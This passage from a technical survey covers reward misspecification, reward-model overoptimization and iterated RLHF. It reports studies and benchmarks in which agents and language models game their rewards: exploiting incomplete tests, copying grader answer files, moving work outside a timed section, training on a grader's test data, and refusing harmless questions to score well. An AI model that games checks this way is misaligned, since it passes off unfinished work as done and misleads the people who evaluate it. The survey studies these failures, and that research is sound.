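The models failed to find the safe policy, but even if they had found it, training might not have reinforced it. A much larger Qwen model completed laps of the boat race without this training and earned an observed reward of only about 24. If the training episodes had the same length, laps and oscillation earned almost the same observed reward, and a few sampled laps would have had little advantage. In the supervisor game, taking the long way round when no supervisor is present earns less observed reward than the short path, so training would have discouraged it. The 14-billion-parameter runs on these two games also stopped before they fully converged.

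A third game gives better evidence that an early success can keep a model from finding a better strategy. The agent has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into water, and the observed reward is exactly what the designers want. The agent loses a point for each step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or the water. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. They lost more points searching for the goal than drowning quickly, so GRPO reinforced the drowning, and they rarely got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal and earned close to the maximum of about 45 points, but other runs of the same model did not.

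## Reward models trained on the agent's own behaviour

Nobody can write a rule that scores answers for helpfulness, so developers often use a reward model trained on judgements of what the policy produces. This adds a second loop to training, in which the policy generates samples, people or other models judge them, and the developers fit a reward model to the judgements. Training then moves the policy towards outputs that score well, some of which are unlike anything the judges have seen.

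Suppose the cleaning robot's designers replace the dirt sensors with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of 500 pairs of videos of the initial policy. That policy ends in a certain storeroom once in 10,000 episodes, so there is only about a 10 percent chance that any of the 1,000 videos shows it. The reward model will still score a storeroom episode, based on what people said about other rooms. If that score is too high, it is a hidden reward error, like the stuck sensor. But people would judge the storeroom correctly if they saw it, so a few more videos from a policy that goes there could correct the error.

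### The precedent in imitation learning

Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert, has a similar problem. The usual method trains the policy to predict the expert's actions in situations the expert encountered. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explained that when such a policy acts for itself, one wrong action can take it into a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no examples to go by and may keep making mistakes.

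Suppose a task has $T$ steps that each cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert visits. Write $C(\pi)$ for the policy's expected total cost and $C(\pi^{E})$ for the expert's. Then

$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi^{E})+T^{2}\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps it can spoil. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which is the maximum possible total, so it is uninformative in this case. Ross and colleagues cite tasks in which the cost actually grows with the square of the length when $\varepsilon$ is small. In one of them, a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but later must use its own previous prediction instead. The formula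 they quote for this task gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

The result is better if the policy has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it visits itself:

$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi^{E})+uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1, and the policy makes about one mistake in 100 steps. If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 5, the extra cost is at most 5. But if a single mistake can spoil every later step, $u$ can be close to 100, and the bound is no better than before.

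To train a policy on the situations it visits itself, Ross and colleagues proposed dataset aggregation, or DAgger:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Run the policy, and ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached.
3. Add these answers to the dataset and train the next policy on all the data so far.
4. Repeat from the second step.

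With unlimited samples per round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of these policies provably does nearly as well in the situations it encounters as the best single policy does on all the collected data. The proof requires a strongly convex loss function (shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point), which neural networks generally do not have.

Training on a reward model pushes the policy towards whichever unfamiliar outputs the reward model scores too high, whereas an imitator gets into unfamiliar situations by accident.

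### Judgements gathered only at the start

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, kept the second loop running throughout training. Their agents played Atari games or controlled simulated robots. While the policy trained on the current reward model, people compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the researchers kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the model assumes that

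$$\Pr(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)}}$$

so a clip that scores one point more should win 73 percent of the time. (They also allowed for a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random.) People judged less than 1 percent of the agents' behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered. When they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the agent performed poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly. The researchers explain that the occupancy distribution shifts during training, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses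 nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won.

The comparisons in this experiment came from a program that used the real game score, so mistaken judgements cannot explain this result. The labels were correct but covered only early play.

### Frozen reward models

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that comparisons from a whole training run may not be enough to train a reliable reward model. They trained agents on nine Atari games, starting from human demonstrations and then using up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest during training. They then froze the reward model from each game's most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

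The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, although a finished reward model should make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. Its predicted reward rose dramatically while its true score collapsed, because it had learned to exploit loopholes in the reward model.

The first agent had trained successfully on earlier versions of the same reward model, and the comparisons came from situations it had visited. The second agent made different discoveries by chance, so it could reach situations the first had never visited. An error in the reward model can therefore go unnoticed in one training run and appear in the next.

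With continuing feedback, Ibarz and colleagues found no persistent reward hacking. Performance sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. They explain that judges can mark an exploit down once it makes up a significant part of the agent's behaviour. But they chose the clips to be judged at random, so judges would rarely see an exploit that appeared in only 1 of 10,000 clips.

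### The overoptimization curve

Atari games have a built-in score that researchers can use as the true reward. In language tasks, measuring the true reward precisely would take a very large number of human judgements. To avoid collecting these, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

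They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial gold score set to 0, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. According to the reinforcement-learning formula, the gold score returns to its initial level when the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

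They attribute the decline mainly to outputs that move away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, even where extra length no longer helps. Random noise in the reward model also lowers the gain, but under their assumptions noise alone would not make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises.

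Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters improved less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend heavily on the training settings.

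### Low error on the judged data

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same distribution as its training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that predicting these comparisons well does not guarantee that the optimized policy will behave well.

Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a reward model's error as its average absolute difference from the true reward on the data distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. If everything a bad policy visits makes up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, then some reward model has an error below $\varepsilon$ but rates that policy at least as high as any other.

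The proof constructs such a reward model. The model is exactly right everywhere except where the bad policy goes, and there it gives the highest possible reward. It is wrong on less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, and never by more than the full range of the reward, so its average error is below $\varepsilon$. Under this model, the bad policy gets the highest possible reward at every step, so no other policy can beat it.

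If there are enough bad policies, no choice of data avoids the problem. Suppose the robot's building has 2,000 storerooms, and for each one there is a policy that goes there and stops. Each of these policies has a true reward of 0, while thorough cleaning earns 10. Whichever videos the designers choose, at least one of these policies appears in no more than 1 in 2,000 of them. A reward model that gives that policy 11 points and is right about everything else has an average error of at most 0.0055 points on the videos. The policy that maximizes this reward goes to the storeroom and cleans nothing.

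Fluri and colleagues also prove that a small enough error guarantees a good policy if the data cover every situation and action. In the example, if thorough cleaning and each storoom make up at least 1 in 4,000 of the videos, an average error below 0.0025 prevents any storeroom from outscoring thorough cleaning. This is because the reward model's errors on the two would have to add up to more than 10 points, which would put its average error above 0.0025. But the rarer the rarest case is in the data, the smaller the average error must be, for the same reason that the visiting-ratio bound grows, and a language model has far more possible answers than any dataset can cover.

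The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a reward model with low error can have a disastrous optimum, but not how often training produces one. The experiments with frozen reward models are better evidence of how often this happens, though most of them used small models and simulated judges.

### How far a fixed set of judgements can go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random share $p$ of the answers relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can improve on the average reward by more than

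$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above average. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. If a fraction $p$ of these are relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons can at most identify the best of about $2pM$ answers. If a policy moves further from its starting point than choosing the best of that many answers would move it, the extra distance adds no true reward and risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

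Extra judgements therefore help little. If $p=1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 38 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained between 97 and 99 percent of the variation.

They also cite Zhu and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a policy trained on a reward model fitted in the ordinary way can fail, while one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds if the data cover the right behaviour. A pessimistic estimate would lower the storeroom's score because so few videos show it.

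The limit applies when developers choose the pairs of answers without any information about the rewards. It therefore does not directly cover a loop in which a policy trained on earlier judgements generates the next answers to be compared.

### Does fresh data solve the problem?

In iterated training, developers collect new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, fit a new reward model, and train the policy again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ of successive rounds add up. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the total gain is

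$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)+\beta d\ln k$$

so fresh data add $\beta d\ln k$. At the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds would give 1.69 times the gold score of one, and four rounds would give 2.39 times. The same assumptions also imply that if every round covered that full distance, ten rounds would give ten times the gain, which is hardly believable. Gao and colleagues note that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds, and did not test it.

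Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such an experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion in place of people. They collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds, and most results come from eight training runs.

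Iteration helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence for every tested way of combining comparisons. One of these methods trained each new reward model only on the latest round's comparisons, so each had no more data than the first. The improvement under this method suggests that the policy the comparisons come from matters, as well as their number.

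Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better still, partly because it provided more of them; a mixed sample of constant size did less well. Old comparisons may also help keep old exploits from returning. Suppose people mark the storeroom down in one round and the robot stops going there. The next round's videos will hardly show the storeroom, and a reward model fitted only to those videos may score it too high again.

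Improvement slowed after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every design. In each round, the gap between the proxy and gold scores grew again once the policy had moved far enough from the judged data. Each new reward model corrects errors that the previous policy exposed, but the next policy can expose others. The gold score was still higher in the fourth round than in any earlier round. It is unknown whether the remaining gap would close after many more rounds or with much larger models.

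The most reliable starting point for each round was the original policy. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had left its outputs with little variety, so a better reward model had few good alternatives to reinforce. The robot is similarly slow to return to cleaning after the technician repairs the sensor. Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

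Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that each round continues from the previous one. This arrangement failed for Wolf and colleagues, but the prediction concerns short rounds, and theirs each ran for 6,000 training steps, long enough to overoptimize. Together, the two papers suggest that developers who want to continue from the latest policy should refresh the reward model before the policy overoptimizes it.

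### Updating the reward model during training

Some newer methods update the reward model and the policy together instead of in separate rounds. *Cooper* (2025) does this, combining rule-based checks with a learned reward model. It reports that updating the reward model counters the reward hacking that often occurs with a fixed one, and that the method performs better than either kind of reward alone. The updates still depend on outside language models, which may make errors of their own.

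*CoRe* (2026) applies a similar idea to video generation. It argues that the main problem with a fixed reward model is the lack of any supervision on the kinds of video that optimization leads the generator to produce, rather than inaccuracy as such. It proposes updating the supervision as the generator's outputs change.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) accepts that such methods reduce the mismatch between the policy's outputs and the reward model's training data. But it warns that adaptation is not enough if the policy and the reward model settle into a new form of hacking that is harder to recognize.

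New judgements cannot correct an error that the judges make consistently. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Judges shown more videos from the same camera would have made the same mistake. Experiments with a gold model leave this problem out, because the gold model's judgement is correct by definition.

People can also introduce errors into a reward model when they try to encourage exploration. Ibarz and colleagues found that people preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. These preferences created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, agents trained on human feedback did clearly worse than agents trained on comparisons based on the game score.

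### When the agent's actions affect what the reward learner concludes

In both Christiano and colleagues' method and Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the policy helps determine the next reward model by supplying the samples that people judge. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats this as a game between the policy and the reward model, and proposes a penalty that targets how sensitive the reward model's parameters are to retraining. Ordinarily, a policy training on the current reward model gets no reward for how its samples will affect the next one. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study what would happen if it were rewarded for this. Their agent maximizes the reward function that it will have learned by the end of the episode, and its actions affect which function it learns.

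In the main example used by Armstrong and colleagues, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can get the larger reward by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function.

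The agent may even accept a loss that is certain under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother loses the agent one point whichever career is right. The agent still asks her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent never accepts such a loss if the process is unriggable, and that any riggable process will lead it to do so under some relabelling of the reward functions.

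An unriggable process can still go wrong. In another example, an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss determines which colour it plays, and it is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two reward functions but not the colours, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can expect more reward if it swaps them, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

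Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. They call a process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. If both parents always give the same answer, the agent's choice of whom to ask doesn't affect the answer it learns.

The paper tests these ideas in a small grid world with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, and a parent on either side. The agent loses 0.1 points per step and treats both careers as equally likely until it asks a parent. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask and went straight for the money. By its own calculation this was worth $\tfrac12\times 10-0.1=4.9$ points, but under the correct reward function it earned −0.1. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process went to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

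This second agent used the paper's proposed remedy, which defines the correct reward function as the one that a fixed default policy would have led to. In the grid world, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer determined the correct reward function whatever the agent did.

For a reward model trained on human judgements, this remedy conflicts with the case for fresh data. If the default were the initial policy, the reward model would depend only on that policy's behaviour, and this same restriction produced the endless rallies in Pong. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that developers must settle much more in advance to make one uninfluenceable. Ibarz and colleagues relied on people responding to new behaviour during training to correct the loopholes their agents found.

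## Whether stronger agents uncover errors that weaker agents missed

The second agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a frozen reward model had the same abilities as the first, so it found new loopholes by chance. A more capable agent can also reach behaviour that a weaker one could not reach even by luck. This is the basis of the common claim that errors present from the start in an unchanging reward function can begin to matter late, as the agent becomes more capable.

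### What "stronger" means

Suppose a stronger agent can end up with any policy that a weaker agent can, and with some others as well. Write $\Pi_{\text{weak}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{strong}}$ for the two sets of policies. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{strong}}}J(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{weak}}}J(\pi)$$

As an agent gets stronger, the highest proxy reward it can reach never falls, but the true reward of the policy that earns it can rise or fall.

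Extra capability can bring an exploit within an agent's reach, but it can also let the agent earn more from the intended task than from the exploit. For example, the cleaning robot's stuck sensor might be behind a heavy door. A robot too weak to open the door cleans as intended and earns 5 points in both proxy and true reward. A stronger robot opens it and earns 20 proxy points and a true reward of 0. But if the stronger robot can also clean thoroughly enough to earn 25 points per episode, cleaning is the better policy even by the proxy, and the stuck sensor does little harm.

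People use "stronger" for at least four different changes:

- A larger network can represent more complicated policies, such as a long route with a different turn at each corridor.
- Longer training gives the same network more rollouts in which to hit a rare exploit, and more updates in which the exploit can spread.
- Finer control or perception makes new actions possible, or lets the agent tell apart situations that used to look the same.
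- Wider exploration makes the agent more likely to try an exploit that it could already have carried out.

Longer training and wider exploration cannot always make up for limited physical ability. If a robot's arm is too weak to open a door, the robot will not reach the sensor behind it, however long it trains or however widely it explores.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the claim in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents of different strengths on the same flawed proxies and measuring the true reward, which they did not use in training. They call an agent's strength its "optimization power" and define it, much as above, as the set of policies the agent can effectively search.

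They used four environments. Three are the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, and Laidlaw and colleagues later used versions of these. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the policy flies a plane along a river.

The table lists the nine proxies and what happened to the true reward as the networks grew.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward in larger networks |
|---|---|---|
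| Traffic | penalizes acceleration too little | no fall |
| Traffic | penalizes lane changes too little | fell suddenly |
| Traffic | rewards average speed instead of short commutes | fell suddenly |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | fell suddenly |
| Pandemic | gives too little weight to health | no fall |
| Pandemic | ignores political cost | fell suddenly |
| Riverraid | gives too little weight to smooth movement | no fall |
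| Riverraid | rewards survival without shooting instead of points | no fall |
| Glucose | rewards low health risk and ignores cost | fell gradually |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly at some network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. It fell for only one of the four proxies that measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured the right thing in too few places. These errors look more dangerous than wrong weights, but nine cases are too few to establish a rule. The researchers built all nine proxies to be flawed, so the proportion that lowered the true reward doesn't show how often real reward functions fail.

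Pan and colleagues mainly varied network size, and the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. They also tested three other kinds of strength, each in one environment. With longer training in Riverraid, the proxy and true rewards both rose at first, and then the true reward fell. In traffic, they rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly unchanged. In the pandemic simulator, they gave the policy better information by testing more of the population, which tended to lower the true reward slightly and had no clear effect on the proxy.

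The results for control and perception are more likely explained by many policies earning nearly the same proxy reward, with finer control changing which of them training settled on. They do not fit the simpler explanation that a stronger agent earns more proxy reward because it has found something new. The Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, apparently the same flaw that did no harm as networks grew, so a proxy can be safe under one kind of extra strength and unsafe under another. Pan and colleagues did not vary exploration.

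### The car that never merges

The clearest sudden change occurred with the average-speed proxy. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars a little. Only larger networks learned to stop the controlled car on the on-ramp, the same exploit that Laidlaw and colleagues later saw.

An example with invented numbers shows how a car that stops on the ramp can raise the average speed while making the average commute longer. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 cars drive at 25 metres per second, so the average speed is 25. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 30, and the average is $20\times 30/21$, or about 28.6. On a road of 3 kilometres, merging gives everybody a commute of 120 seconds. When the car stops, 20 drivers need 100 seconds and one never arrives. If the simulation ends after 1,000 seconds and that time is counted as the stuck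 driver's commute, the average commute rises to about 143 seconds. The stopped car adds only a single zero to the average speed, however long it waits, but its commute keeps growing until the simulation ends.

Braking is simple enough that a network could do it by giving the same command in every situation. Pan and colleagues' example of a well-behaved policy for this task came from a network with a single layer of four units. The smaller networks could therefore probably have represented the exploit, but training did not lead them to it. The experiment shows that size made a difference, but not why.

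The suddenness of the jump may also be misleading, because each network size is a separate training run. The jump is between finished agents, so behavior need not have changed suddenly within any run. The way exploits spread during training could alone produce such jumps. Once an agent starts using an exploit regularly, it tends to use it in nearly all episodes, so most runs end with the exploit in either nearly every episode or hardly any. If larger networks found the exploit in 60 percent of runs and smaller ones in 20 percent, a chart with few runs at each size could still show a sharp jump. Pan and colleagues' published collections contain between 10 and 23 policies per task, spread over different sizes.

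Whatever the cause, the trend among smaller networks did not predict the fall, and comparing actions often failed to reveal it even afterwards. The researchers used three measures of how differently a policy acts from a trusted policy, which came from a small or medium-sized network. For the average-speed proxy, the three measures ranked a bad policy as more unusual than an acceptable one 53, 55 and 71 percent of the time, respectively, where guessing would give 50. Each measure scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tasks.

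### When the extra skill did no harm

In one Riverraid proxy, the plane earned reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better, so they survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints. The proxy omitted most of what the game rewards, but flying well increased both rewards. Some agents found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running, which is a perfect way to survive without shooting. Even so, the overall trend with network size was harmless.

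In two of the harmful cases, the harm is debatable. When the pandemic proxy left out political cost, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one did, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. People might resent strict rules when hospitals look empty, and the true reward penalizes that resentment, but some governments would accept the trade. In the glucose simulator, the larger network's treatment caused fewer dangerous blood-sugar lows but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so for the treatment to cost more overall, the network must have used more than about 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevented. A patient who can afford the insulin may still prefer that treatment. In both cases the larger network was better at doing what the proxy rewarded, and it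 used no loophole in the code.

### Why a high correlation gave no warning

Checking how closely a proxy tracks the true reward does not always reveal that the proxy is dangerous. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two rewards over 30 rollouts of a policy from the first 1 percent of training, and again over 30 rollouts of the same network at its highest proxy reward. The correlation was positive in most cases and still high after training, though lower than at the start. In some of those cases, the true reward fell.

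Rollouts of a single policy differ mainly by chance. Light traffic tends to improve both the proxy reward (average speed) and the true reward (commute times), and heavy traffic makes both worse, so the two rewards can rise and fall together under any fixed policy. Switching to a policy that exploits the proxy can still raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, even if the two are closely correlated under each policy separately. An early policy also hardly ever visits the situations in which the exploit would raise the proxy reward.

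The check was somewhat useful. The average-speed proxy was the only one with a negative correlation, and the negatively correlated rewards showed the most hacking, while the most highly correlated pairs showed none. A negative correlation is a good reason to reject a proxy, but a fairly high positive correlation is little reason to trust one.

### Language models under one flawed reward

Pan and colleagues' agents were small networks in simulators. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied how longer training affects a language model. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. They measured the true reward with a complete set of tests that was not used in training.

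The score on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86, while the score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. At about step 164, hacks made up a quarter of rollouts in two consecutive evaluations for the first time. A developer who stopped at step 100 would have had the best version of the model and seen little hacking.

The model seems to have learned how to exploit the tests before it began doing so regularly. Beigi and colleagues regularly questioned it about a fixed set of solutions. Its answers showed that it could judge correctness from about step 27, predict what the tests would accept from about step 47, and describe how to exploit them from about step 103. They also switched a model that already hacked to the complete tests for 80 steps, which reduced hacking to 3 percent of rollouts. After they switched it back, hacking returned to 25 percent in 22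 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Since hacking spread quickly when a small share of rollouts already used the exploit, most of the original delay must have come from finding or learning it.

Model size had the opposite effect in an experiment with images. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of one Qwen model to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals, so a model could score well by refusing harmless questions. A much larger Qwen model, used only for evaluation, judged which outputs were hacks.

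| Parameters | Outputs judged to be hacks |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

Models of every size can refuse a question, so the smaller ones could already use this exploit, which explains why hacking did not increase with size. It does not explain why hacking fell, because this reward gave nothing extra for a correct answer. Larger models may start with a stronger tendency to answer, or the same training may have changed them less, but the experiment does not separate these possibilities. The problem persisted in the largest model, whose output the judge rated below that of the same model before reinforcement learning in 54.9 percent of comparisons. A better reward, which compared answers with a reference, reduced the largest model's hacking rate to 11.9 percent.

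The training algorithm also affected the result. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. As model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67.2 to 45.5 percent under the DAPO algorithm but stayed at 67 to 68 percent under RLOO.

### What finished models do with an easy exploit

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 finished models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks such as cleaning data, searching log files and speeding up code. The tasks left shortcuts available, much as common test set-ups do. Thaman applied fixed rules to the logs of each run to identify exploits. One task was to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two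 calls.

The benchmark also has harder variants of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits on time and memory but the same shortcuts. Six of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
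| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

How well a model solves the tasks hardly predicts how often it uses exploits. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the share of tasks solved and the exploit rate is about 0.26, and the model that solved the most tasks used no exploits on the standard versions.

The most informative comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, which share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples, whereas R1-Zero was trained directly with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was higher in all four families of tasks and 23 times higher overall, though it solved only slightly more tasks. The two models are the same size, so size cannot be the cause. Thaman describes the comparison as observational because the models' training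 after pretraining also differed in other ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls the comparison suggestive and does not infer a general effect of scale from exploit rates in different models.

Thaman points out that at each of the four companies, the model more strongly shaped by reinforcement learning for reasoning had the higher exploit rate. For Anthropic this was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is older than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and solved fewer tasks, so the more capable of the two exploited less. Some of the smallest reported rates are hard to reconcile with the stated sample. With 10 instances per family and six steps per instance, a single exploit would be 1.7 percent, but the rate reported for DeepSeek-V3 in one family is 0.4 percent. The difference between V3 and R1-Zero is much larger than this discrepancy.

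Task difficulty affected exploit rates more consistently than model strength did. When the honest solution grew from a median of 12 tool calls to 23 and the shortcuts stayed the same, exploit rates rose or stayed the same for all 13 models. This agrees with the robot example, where the choice depended on what honest work could earn. Most models could do the standard tasks honestly. When Thaman restricted file access and tightened the checks, exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, and the share of tasks solved hardly changed.

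The benchmark measures how often these models carry habits from earlier training over to new tasks. The models were not learning from the benchmark, so it does not directly test what happens when a stronger policy trains on an old reward.

### Two exploits that earlier models had not used

Anthropic gives successive models the same set of automatically scored research tasks. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports that the model used two exploits that no earlier model had used on those tasks.

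In one task, Mythos Preview had to make the training of a language model run faster. It noticed that the program called a function outside the timed section, and it moved all the relevant computation into that function so that the timed section only looked up a finished result. In the other task, it had to forecast a series of measurements. It found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the final scores.

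The earlier models presumably had the same opportunities. But Anthropic does not report how many attempts each model made, so luck may explain part of the difference. The results also come from tests, not training, though Anthropic did find rare exploits in the model's training runs.

The same document reports that Mythos Preview hacked less often than all of Anthropic's previous models on coding tasks designed to have no honest solution. Its hacking rate was substantially lower on tasks that involve operating a computer through the screen. Anthropic attributes the model's remaining risk mainly to its greater capabilities and the new uses they allow, rather than to worse behaviour in general. A model can thus find kinds of exploit that its predecessors missed while using exploits less often overall.

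### Smaller gaps in stronger models

The most direct challenge to the claim comes from Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and revise their code until it passed them. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap

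$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. Stronger models had smaller gaps, with strength measured by a general knowledge test called MMLU.

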